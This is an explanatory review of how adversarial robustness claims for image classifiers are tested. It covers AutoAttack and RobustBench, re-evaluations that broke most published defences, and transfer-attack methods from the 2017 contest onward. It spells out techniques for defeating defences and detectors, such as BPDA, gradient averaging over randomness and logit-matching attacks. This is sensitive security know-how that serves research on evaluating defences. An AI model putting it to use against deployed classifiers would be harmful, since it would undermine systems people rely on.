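Mądry's group hoped that researchers who proposed later defences would issue similar challenges. Such a challenge can reveal a lot about one network, but it doesn't show how that network compares with others unless many researchers issue one. The group's own challenge also became a standard test for new attacks. The *RobustBench* paper warns that some attacks may have overfitted to the challenge networks through repeated use, and notes that the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard differed by only 0.03 percentage points. In 2021, Tsinghua University's TSAIL group and Alibaba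 Security ran a broader contest in which teams submitted white-box attacks, and the first stage tried each attack on 15 defences.

### AutoAttack: four attacks and no settings

An open challenge needs people willing to attack, and a new defence may attract none, but a fixed suite of attacks needs only computing time. The warm-up round of Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* used a small suite, testing each defence on images from SPSA, the Boundary Attack and a search over spatial changes.

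In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the evaluator's choices altogether. They had seen papers overstate robustness despite trying to follow the 2019 guidelines, and they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model.

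Its core is APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD. In AutoAttack each run has 100 steps and works as follows:

1. The attack begins with a step of twice the budget. Every later move combines three-quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move.
2. It checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the highest loss has not risen since.
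4. After halving, it goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, for example, the attack starts with a step size of 16/255. It keeps this size if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, and otherwise halves it to 8/255. Large steps at the start let it search widely, and smaller steps later let it improve on the best point found. When more computation allows a longer run, the wide search also lasts longer.

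The four attacks are:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, run once for each of nine target labels.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, run for the same nine labels.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and sees only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries.

The nine target labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. If z_y is the logit of the true label, z_t that of the target and z₁ to z₄ the four largest logits in order, the targeted loss is

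−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

If the true label's output is 6, the target's is 4 and two others are 3 and 1, the loss is −2 / (6 − 2), or −0.5. As with the untargeted DLR loss, making a model's outputs extreme isn't enough to defeat the attack. Targeting each label in turn can reduce accuracy much further. On one network by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.41 per cent under the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts and 35.93 per cent under the targeted version.

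AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model survives all four attacks on it. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that survives to the end has gone through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. The results for five CIFAR-10 models, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, show why Croce and Hein wanted attacks of different kinds (accuracies in per cent):

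| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

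On the top two networks, any of the three gradient-based attacks would have given nearly the right answer. On each of the other three, at least one attack fails badly, and which one varies. FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all but was the best single attack on Wang and Zhang's network. The combined figure for that network is more than two points below FAB's because the attacks succeed on different images.

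On MNIST, Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks on eight of nine models and tied on the ninth, where another attack also reduced accuracy to zero. On the network from Mądry's challenge, it reduced accuracy to 88.56 per cent, compared with 90.57 per cent for the better of the two APGD runs. The whole suite reduced it to 88.50 per cent without any tuning, which was half a point higher than the lowest accuracy outside attackers had achieved by 2021.

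### How far the published claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had claimed for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The paper behind the exception had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its figure. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points. For the randomised defences, APGD averaged 20 gradients at every step.

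Some of the smaller drops may not mean much, because several authors had tested on only part of the test set. But the larger drops changed the ranking of the defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the five highest claimed robust accuracies ranged from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. Under AutoAttack, four of those five models scored below 37 per cent, worse than the network Mądry's group had published in 2017. The other, which had the third-highest claim, fell only from 62.5 to 59.53 per cent, the best result of the 25.

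This is strong evidence that authors were using weak attacks, and that an off-the-shelf test would have shown it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and do not call it the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and Hein then joined researchers from Princeton and EPFL in Lausanne to build a leaderboard on top of AutoAttack. The *RobustBench* paper identifies problems with earlier attempts. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences, ran no attacks itself and received too few from other people. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case. RobustBench therefore has a standard test for every entry, no closing date, and a fixed perturbation budget that matches the one used to train the models. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the L-infinity norm, and 0.5 for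 CIFAR-10 in L2.

A model must meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general, which excludes defences that round the input to a few values.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Defences that break these conditions often stop standard attacks without being much more robust. Testing them properly requires attacks designed for each one, and there is no standard way to design them. The maintainers admit that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if a reliable test appears. They put trustworthy scores ahead of accepting every kind of defence. Of the two leading defences of 2017, the denoiser would qualify but the random resizing would not.

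Entrants must also have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained model, but they don't have to publish the model. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model using the entrants' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified and can remove it if the model never arrives. By 2021 the leaderboards held more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download over 80 of the models with a few lines of code. People who invent attacks could therefore test them on many more models than the two networks from Mądry's group.

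### A known target for designers

Everyone who designs a defence now knows which four attacks it will face. This can distort the scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose a group trains three versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50 per cent, and AutoAttack puts them at 50.5, 51 and 54 per cent. The group publishes the third, which is the version on which AutoAttack works worst, and the leaderboard will repeat the overestimate because it runs the same attacks.

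In the *RobustBench* paper, the clearest case of AutoAttack overstating robustness is the k-winners-take-all defence. Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, did much better on it than any of the gradient-based attacks, a typical sign of gradient masking. When the maintainers ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. Pintor and colleagues got a similar 9 per cent with a repaired gradient attack on 100 images. AutoAttack had therefore overstated the model's robustness by a factor of at least 2.5, though it had already shown that most of the originally claimed 52.4 per cent was false. The defence predates AutoAttack, so the overestimate reflects a gap in the suite rather than a deliberate attempt to evade it.

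The maintainers responded in three ways. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, and the leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable. In 2021 the only entry marked this way was k-winners-take-all. A second column on the leaderboard gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any valid attack. The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which the project's description of RobustBench calls complementary to AutoAttack.

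The warning is useful, but it depends on Square Attack succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, so a defence that stops both would not trigger it. It can also appear when little is wrong. Mądry's MNIST network would probably trigger it, although years of outside attacks lowered its measured accuracy to only half a point below AutoAttack's figure. The second column depends on the attacks people submit. If nobody has tried anything else on a model, it repeats the AutoAttack score, and RobustML had already shown that volunteers rarely come forward.

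None of this seems to have mattered much for the models at the top of the leaderboard in 2021. When their developers added another strong attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack, the first three entries lost between 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points. The best entries were all variants of adversarial training, whose gradients are usable, and AutoAttack was evidently close to the limit of what known attacks could do to them. AttackBench later ranked a targeted version of APGD first in the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10. An AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence about an adversarially trained network but weaker evidence about a new kind of defence, where readers most need a reliable test.

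One solution is to change the suite from time to time. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes letting a program choose the combination of attacks, with AutoAttack's components as building blocks. The RobustBench maintainers say they will adopt another attack if it needs no tuning and consistently beats AutoAttack with a similar amount of computation. Old and new scores would then not be comparable, but the maintainers hold most of the models and could retest them.

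As of mid-2026, the leaderboard and the suite were still the usual reference. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises its leaderboard for leaving out ordinary, non-robust models, without which readers cannot easily see how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. It finds that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary ones, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

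*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows how researchers outside the field now use AutoAttack. It refers to the 2019 guidelines, which recommend adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged, and presents AutoAttack as the community's response. It runs the suite on 1,024 images at several budgets. AutoAttack provides variety, and its step-size rule helps with convergence, but it runs the same way on every model, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

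## Judging a claim that a model is robust

In the CleverHans report, Papernot and colleagues take high accuracy under the library's attacks as an assurance of robustness, but Kurakin and colleagues, reporting on the NIPS 2017 contest, distrust any suite of attacks that a defence's inventor prepared in advance. The two reports differ on this even though they share five authors, including Goodfellow and Kurakin.

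The contest report is right, and the people who built the libraries soon agreed. Papernot, Goodfellow, Kurakin and two of Foolbox's three creators helped write the 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The guidelines warn that running even the best available attacks at their default settings is not sufficient. The attacks' inventors tuned them against older defences, so a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

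### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Let S be a set of attacks, and let a(x) be the altered input that attack a makes from x. If an input counts as correct only when the model survives every attack in S, the measured accuracy is

A_S(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every a in S

The true robust accuracy A(ε) requires the right answer at every point within the budget. Each a(xᵢ) is one of those points, so an input that passes the stricter test also passes the test with S, and

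A(ε) ≤ A_S(ε)

Adding an attack to S can only lower A_S or leave it unchanged. The gap between A_S and the model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose adversarial examples every attack in S missed. The size of this gap cannot be determined from the attack results.

Nobody can close the gap by trying every point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 lets each one take up to 17 levels. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits, and AutoAttack tries roughly 6,900 of them. Random sampling does not help much either. The 2019 guidelines give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately instead of sampling at random.

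Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Only a proof can show this. Some defences come with a certificate that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a particular image, and these certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If certificates cover 40 of 100 images and attacks break 35 others, the true robust accuracy is between 40 and 65 per cent.

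Certificates cover only the images someone has checked, and for most networks the calculation is too large. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), certified defences did not yet match the robustness of adversarial training. Most claims therefore rest on an upper bound, and a reader has to judge how hard anyone tried to lower it.

### Three rounds of re-evaluation

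Three studies attacked published defences again. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested methods that try to recognise and reject adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested a selection of defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences.

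| Study | Tested | Failed | Attacks in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | FGSM, JSMA or L-BFGS in several cases |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly | A single gradient step, PGD or a variant, Carlini-Wagner |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | PGD and Carlini-Wagner, often adapted to an earlier defence |

Thirty of the 32 defences failed. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and one was the method developed by Mądry's group. These figures do not give a failure rate for all defences, because the 2020 study picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and Carlini worked on all three studies. But the 2020 team did not choose defences based on the results, it released its attack code, and every group of inventors that replied to its messages acknowledged that the attacks worked.

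### Weak attacks and detectors

Many of the detectors seemed effective because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks. One, by Metzen and colleagues, examines the activations in a network's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99 per cent of examples made with FGSM or JSMA. When they used their own attack, without adapting it to the detector, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent of the examples and also rejected 28 per cent of ordinary images.

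Another detector relied on a real difference between clean and altered digits that was specific to the MNIST dataset. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and most attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who knows about a detector can attack it together with the classifier. If the detector is a separate network with output D, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "natural", Carlini and Wagner add one more label to the classifier and give it the score

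(D + 1) × the highest score of any ordinary label

If the highest ordinary score is 8 and D is 0.5, the new label's score is 12, which is the highest, so the combined system rejects the image. If D is −0.25, the new label scores only 6, and the system outputs the ordinary label. The attacker can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined system and aim for an ordinary label. The attack succeeded every time against one such detector on MNIST, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

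Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. A poor copy could make a detector look worse than it was, but for several detectors they first reproduced the good results against weak attacks.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

By 2018, iterative attacks had become standard in tests of new defences. Seven of the nine ICLR defences resisted them through what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Some defences contain a step without a usable derivative, some make random choices, and some pass the image through so many calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

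Thermometer encoding, for example, has no usable derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that shows how many thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.71 flips the seventh digit, but raising it to 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the gradient at 0.66 is zero.

Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defence unchanged to get its answer, but computes the gradient by replacing the broken step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Here, the replacement uses digits that rise gradually with the pixel value. If the defence cleans the image and returns something close to the original, the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

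The thermometer encoding paper reported 50 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and 80 per cent with adversarial training added. BPDA reduced these figures to zero and 30 per cent. The 30 per cent is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against an attack that could not find its weak points.

Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, failed for a simpler reason. Its inventors had tested it with one gradient step, computed from one random draw. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each, accuracy fell to zero at the same perturbation budget of 0.031.

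Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, failed only partially, keeping 55 per cent accuracy on MNIST under attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that even this accuracy depends on the defence's imperfect search for the nearest image, and that a good search would make the defence less accurate.

### Adaptive attacks that were still too weak

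Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose inventors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all 13 of the defences they chose to test, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what would break their own.

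One of the 13, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. It detects PGD examples because the classifier is far too confident in the wrong label, and Carlini-Wagner examples because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them back across it. The Odds are Odd also tested an adaptive attack, PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, but this still made the classifier too confident. The paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4 per cent.

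Tramèr and colleagues changed what the attack was trying to achieve. They took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and altered x until the logits z matched, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

The classifier then responds to the altered image as it would to a typical member of the other class, without too much confidence and without placing it too close to the boundary. The simpler version of the detector caught 17 per cent of these images. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and every image fooled the classifier.

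Carlini and Wagner met the same difficulty in 2017. One detector they attacked runs a network many times with random neurons switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. Their first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. They then minimised the sum of the losses over many fixed versions of the network, and 98 per cent of the images evaded the detector. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly good defence. The detector still did better than the others, because on CIFAR-10 the change needed to fool it was about five times larger, though still invisible to people.

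Randomness can also produce errors unrelated to the attack. A generative classifier in the 2020 study misclassified unaltered test images 5 to 10 per cent of the time, because its scores varied from run to run. At 5 per cent per try, someone who submits the same image ten times has a 40 per cent chance of at least one error. An evaluator has to decide whether such errors count, and should state the decision in the threat model.

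Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. Their result for the k-winners-take-all defence supports this. Its inventors claimed 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained version. AutoAttack, with its fixed settings, reduced this to 18.50 per cent, while an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image reduced it to 0.16 per cent.

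### The DEEPSEC comparison

Xiang Ling and colleagues tried to settle such questions with DEEPSEC, a platform for testing many defences at once. They presented it at a leading security conference, and their paper, *DEEPSEC* (2019), recommends it as a benchmark platform for later research. The project's web page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) argued that most of the results were worthless, and also brought a poster of the critique to the same conference.

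His main objection is that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested every defence on those same images. The DEEPSEC paper calls this white-box testing, but these are transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so a transfer test can hardly refute any claim of robust accuracy below about 50 per cent.

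Carlini also found faulty code in DEEPSEC. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM succeeded on 30.4 per cent of images, while his own version succeeded on 66 per cent against the same model. DEEPSEC's JSMA succeeded on 76 per cent, while the CleverHans version succeeded on 95 per cent. DEEPSEC's version of Mądry's adversarial training mixed in clean images, used too small a network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These faults may be why DEEPSEC ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found a serious flaw in each, but he did not check the other 24 methods. He also co-wrote the CleverHans report, so he was recommending a library he had worked on, but his comparisons are specific enough for others to repeat.

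Another problem was that DEEPSEC averaged results from different norms, with weights that Carlini puts at 50 per cent for L-infinity, 45 per cent for L2 and 5 per cent for L0. Suppose a defence keeps 20 per cent accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 95 per cent under L2 and 100 per cent under L0. Its average is about 58 per cent, yet an attacker using L-infinity attacks succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

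Success rates can mislead when attacks are tested on different sets of images. DEEPSEC reported that a one-step attack aimed at the least likely label succeeded 39 per cent of the time against the adversarially trained model, while the iterative version succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time. But DEEPSEC tested each attack using only the images that had already fooled the undefended model. The one-step attack had 134 such images out of 1,000, so 39 per cent means about 52 successes. The iterative attack had all 1,000, so 16.3 per cent means 163 successes. DEEPSEC did not test the one-step attack's other 866 images against the trained model. About 111 of them, or 13 per cent, would have had to succeed for the two attacks to be level.

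DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two attacks has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and a gap of less than about 19 points could easily be due to chance. This much variation is odd, because FGSM makes no random choices. Drawing 1,000 new test images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, and Carlini does not say where the rest comes from.

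The closest thing to a public reply is in a thread that Carlini opened on the project's GitHub page under the user name carlini (2019). One participant, apparently a DEEPSEC developer, answered that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one, and that users can run DEEPSEC's attacks on most of the defended models by swapping the model file. Carlini replied on 16 March that they had "fundamental disagreements" about what a security evaluation is. The code was last changed on 21 May 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*.

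The first answer is true but does not help DEEPSEC. Every attack, adaptive or not, gives an upper bound, which is a reason to look for the lowest one. The second makes its case worse, since the developers could have run the stronger test with the software they already had. Carlini accepts the published figures as a measure of how well adversarial examples transfer, and they are still useful for that if the code is correct.

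### Checks and their warning signs

The 2019 guidelines contain a long checklist for people who test a defence or read about one. Its most useful checks can go in this order:

1. Ask what the attacker knows. A claim is suspect if it holds only while the method stays secret. A defender may keep a secret such as fresh random numbers, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries.
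2. Run the same attack on the model without the defence, and on a randomised defence with its random choices fixed. If the attack still fails, the attack is broken.
3. Remove the limit on the perturbation. Every attack should eventually succeed on every image. DEEPSEC's MNIST results failed even the milder test that success should grow with the budget, since attackers with 0.6 did worse than attackers with 0.2.
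4. Compare one step with many. If the one-step attack does better, the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
5. Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the first run was too short.
6. Try attacks that ignore the gradient, including transfer attacks and at least 10,000 random changes per image. They should rarely break an image that survived the gradient attack. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, where transfer attacks left 67 per cent accuracy and the supposedly stronger white-box attack left 80.
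7. Change the objective, for example by aiming at each wrong label in turn. If this breaks many more images, the original loss was a poor guide.
8. Combine the attacks image by image. A paper that reports only a separate average for each attack hides how few images survive all of them.

These are warning signs of a flawed test, but they can be false alarms, as the sixth check is for Mądry's MNIST network. The guidelines describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and say that some useless defences would probably pass every item. They also advise against following the list mechanically, which is good advice but hard for a reviewer to enforce.

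Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds to the list rather than replacing items on it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues recommend less common attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* argues for the full accuracy curve. The curve gives readers more information but weakens the third check. A curve built from the smallest change found for each image cannot rise as the budget grows, even if the attack is poor, so the reader can only check whether it reaches zero.

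Old mistakes still turn up in new papers. The paper introducing a defence called Sabre claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 per cent at a budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the result to gradient masking caused by a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to zero. Sabre's inventors then added a component not described in their paper, but it contained a second bug. Correcting one more line left the model less robust than the baseline. An outsider had to read the code to find each bug, and in 2019 the guidelines reported only one paper that re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

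## Judging how far the shared tools directed research

The checks in the guidelines help a reader judge a single paper. A weakness shared by hundreds of papers is harder to notice because each paper looks normal beside the others. If the libraries and the 2017 contest led researchers to repeat the same choices, these shared tools may have affected the field's findings as well as its methods.

### What would count as influence

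Researchers may settle on the same method because it works well, or copy it from a paper older than any of the tools, so a method's popularity does not by itself show that the tools influenced them. A better sign is that later researchers kept a rule that made sense only in its original setting.

Transfer attacks are the best place to look for such rules, because the 2017 contest tested nothing else:

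| Feature of the contest | Reason at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs with ImageNet labels | No team could have tuned its entry to them | Anyone can download the development images |
| Budgets of at most 16/255 | People see slight noise, but undefended networks make many errors | Later attacks often succeed at 8/255 |
| A new random budget for each batch | Every attack faced the same draw | Each later paper makes its own draw |
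| The winner's ten steps on eight networks | They fitted into 500 seconds per batch | Later papers have no time limit |
| The three top defences | They led the ranking in October 2017 | White-box attacks broke the first two within months |

The time limit may not fully explain the ten steps. The winning attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch, which left time for about one more step. But Dong and colleagues also used ten steps in untimed experiments on single networks.

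### Input diversity and the contest's winner as a baseline

The team behind the randomised runner-up soon turned its defence into an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, changed one part of MI-FGSM, the winning method:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓL(T(xₙ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(T(xₙ), y)‖₁

With probability p, T enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. When p is 0, the attack is identical to MI-FGSM. The idea is that an image which fools the source network at many sizes depends less on that network's peculiarities. With a budget of 15, examples built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for MI-FGSM.

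Xie and colleagues then recreated the contest. They used its random budgets and the winner's eight networks and ten steps, and attacked the top three defences and three official baselines. They report an average success rate of 73.0 per cent, against 66.4 per cent for their own rerun of the winning method. The last column below comes from the organisers' worst-case scores and shows how often the most damaging contest entry fooled each defence (all figures in per cent):

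| Target | MI-FGSM, rerun | With input diversity | Most damaging contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 14.9 | 20.0 | 88.2 |
| iyswim | 45.7 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Anil Thomas | 46.6 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| Average of the three defences | 35.7 | 51.4 | 78.8 |
| Average of the three baselines | 97.1 | 94.5 | |
| Average of all six | 66.4 | 73.0 | |

Input diversity added an average of 6.6 points across the baselines and defences, but 15.7 points on the three defences alone. The overall average is lower because all three baselines were among the eight networks that the attack used, so it had their parameters and was almost certain to succeed on them even without input diversity. The largest gain was on iyswim, the team's own defence, which uses the same random resizing as the attack. Xie and colleagues point out that the other two defences transform images quite differently, and the attack gained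 on those as well.

The last column is more worrying because, for each of the three defences, some entry from 2017 had already fooled more images than the improved attack did. For TSAIL's denoiser the gap was very large. The comparison is a little unfair, because it picks the best of about 150 attacks for each defence in hindsight. Even so, it shows that the contest's winner, MI-FGSM, was a weak baseline against these three defences. It had won on its average score across about a hundred defences, many of them much easier to fool.

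The ranking also affected which defences later researchers attacked. Xie and colleagues attacked only the top three because they had limited resources. This left out Rafael Moraes's entry, which ranked 24th by average performance but first by worst-case performance.

### Ghost networks and the random budgets

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) used the same test for another extension of MI-FGSM. Five of its six authors had also worked on input diversity. Attacking many networks at once helps transfer, but training them takes a lot of computation, so the team made variants of a single network, which takes much less.

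A ghost network is a trained network with small random changes. In some networks, the attack switches off a few activations in every block. In others, it multiplies each skip connection, which carries a block's input past the block to its output, by a random number between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ. Li's team set Λ for each network so that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. The attack draws a new ghost at every step, so ten steps on ten ghosts take about as much computation as ten steps on the original.

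With ResNet-50 as the source and MI-FGSM as the attack, examples from the unaltered network fooled other networks 29.4 per cent of the time on average. Examples from a single ghost, a damaged copy of the network, did so only 17.4 per cent of the time, because the damage makes it a worse source. Using ten ghosts, a different one at each step, raised the rate to 39.4 per cent, presumably because their faults differ and the attack cannot adapt to any one of them.

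In the recreated contest, ghost networks raised the average success rate on the top three defences from 33.57 per cent, the winner's official result in 2017, to 39.59 per cent. When Xie and colleagues reran the winner's method on the same defences, they got 35.7 per cent and attributed the difference to the random budgets. Part of the six-point gain could therefore be due to chance.

This is plausible because each run has 50 batches, each with a randomly drawn budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16. A run's average budget has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, and attacks succeed on more images when the budgets are slightly larger. This didn't matter in the contest, where every attack received the same budgets, but it adds noise when a paper compares its results with those from someone else's draw. A fixed list of budgets would have avoided the problem.

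Li and colleagues also left input diversity out of this test, although it had reached 51.4 per cent on the same three defences. The two methods can be combined, so they are not strictly alternatives. But a reader who saw only the comparison with the 2017 winner would think 39.59 per cent was close to the best known result.

Both teams departed from the contest's setup in their other experiments, where they used ImageNet validation images and budgets of 15 and 8. They set the number of steps with the rule that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had introduced with BIM in 2016, which gives about 19 steps for a budget of 15 and ten for a budget of 8. The practice of using few steps is therefore older than the contest. It too began for a reason specific to its original setting, to save computation in a white-box attack.

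### More steps, different conclusions

Short runs turned out to matter a great deal for targeted transfer attacks. TSAIL's team found targeted transfer extremely difficult in 2017, as did later researchers, some of whom trained extra models for every target label to get around this.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, suspected that the simpler attacks had merely been run for too few steps. They describe taking 20 steps or fewer as common practice and cite four earlier papers as examples. In their own tests they kept other parts of the contest's set-up, namely its 1,000 development images, the target labels supplied with them and a budget of 16, which they also call common practice. They downloaded the images from a folder in the CleverHans repository, so the library had made the contest's data easy to reuse.

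They combined momentum, input diversity and a third method, which smooths the gradient to imitate the effect of shifting the image slightly. They then compared three losses. Cross-entropy was the usual choice. Po+Trip came from an earlier paper that had tried to stop the gradient shrinking during the attack. The third, which they call the logit loss, simply raises the target label's logit. For examples built on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, the targeted success rates were (in per cent):

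| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |

After 20 steps the three losses look almost equally good. After 300, the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues explain this with the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the target's logit zₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability:

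cross-entropy: −1 + pₜ

logit loss: −1

When the source network gives the target a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy derivative has shrunk to −0.01, while the other derivative is still −1. The smaller derivative can't be the whole explanation, because the attack rescales each gradient and then keeps only the signs, so a uniformly smaller gradient would move the image just as far. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy also lowers the rival labels' scores, which may exploit details of the source network that other networks lack.

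Other inherited conditions changed the results as well. Zhao and colleagues found three cases in which the order of two methods reversed:

| Condition | Easier or more usual setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20: Po+Trip 56.8, cross-entropy 51.6 | 100: Po+Trip 84.4, cross-entropy 87.7 |
| Budget | 16/255: TTP 79.6, logit 75.9 | 8/255: TTP 37.5, logit 44.5 |
| Target label | Second most likely: cross-entropy 89.9, logit 83.8 | Least likely: cross-entropy 25.1, logit 52.8 |

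TTP, one of the computationally intensive methods, trains a separate image generator for each target label. In this test, it outperforms the logit loss at the usual perturbation budget but does worse at half that budget.

The choice of source networks can also hide differences between losses. A common test, like the contest winner's, attacks several networks at once and then tries the resulting images on a target whose design resembles one of them. In this test, all three losses succeeded between 84 and 88 per cent of the time after 100 steps. The logit loss did clearly better than the others when the target's design differed from every source network's.

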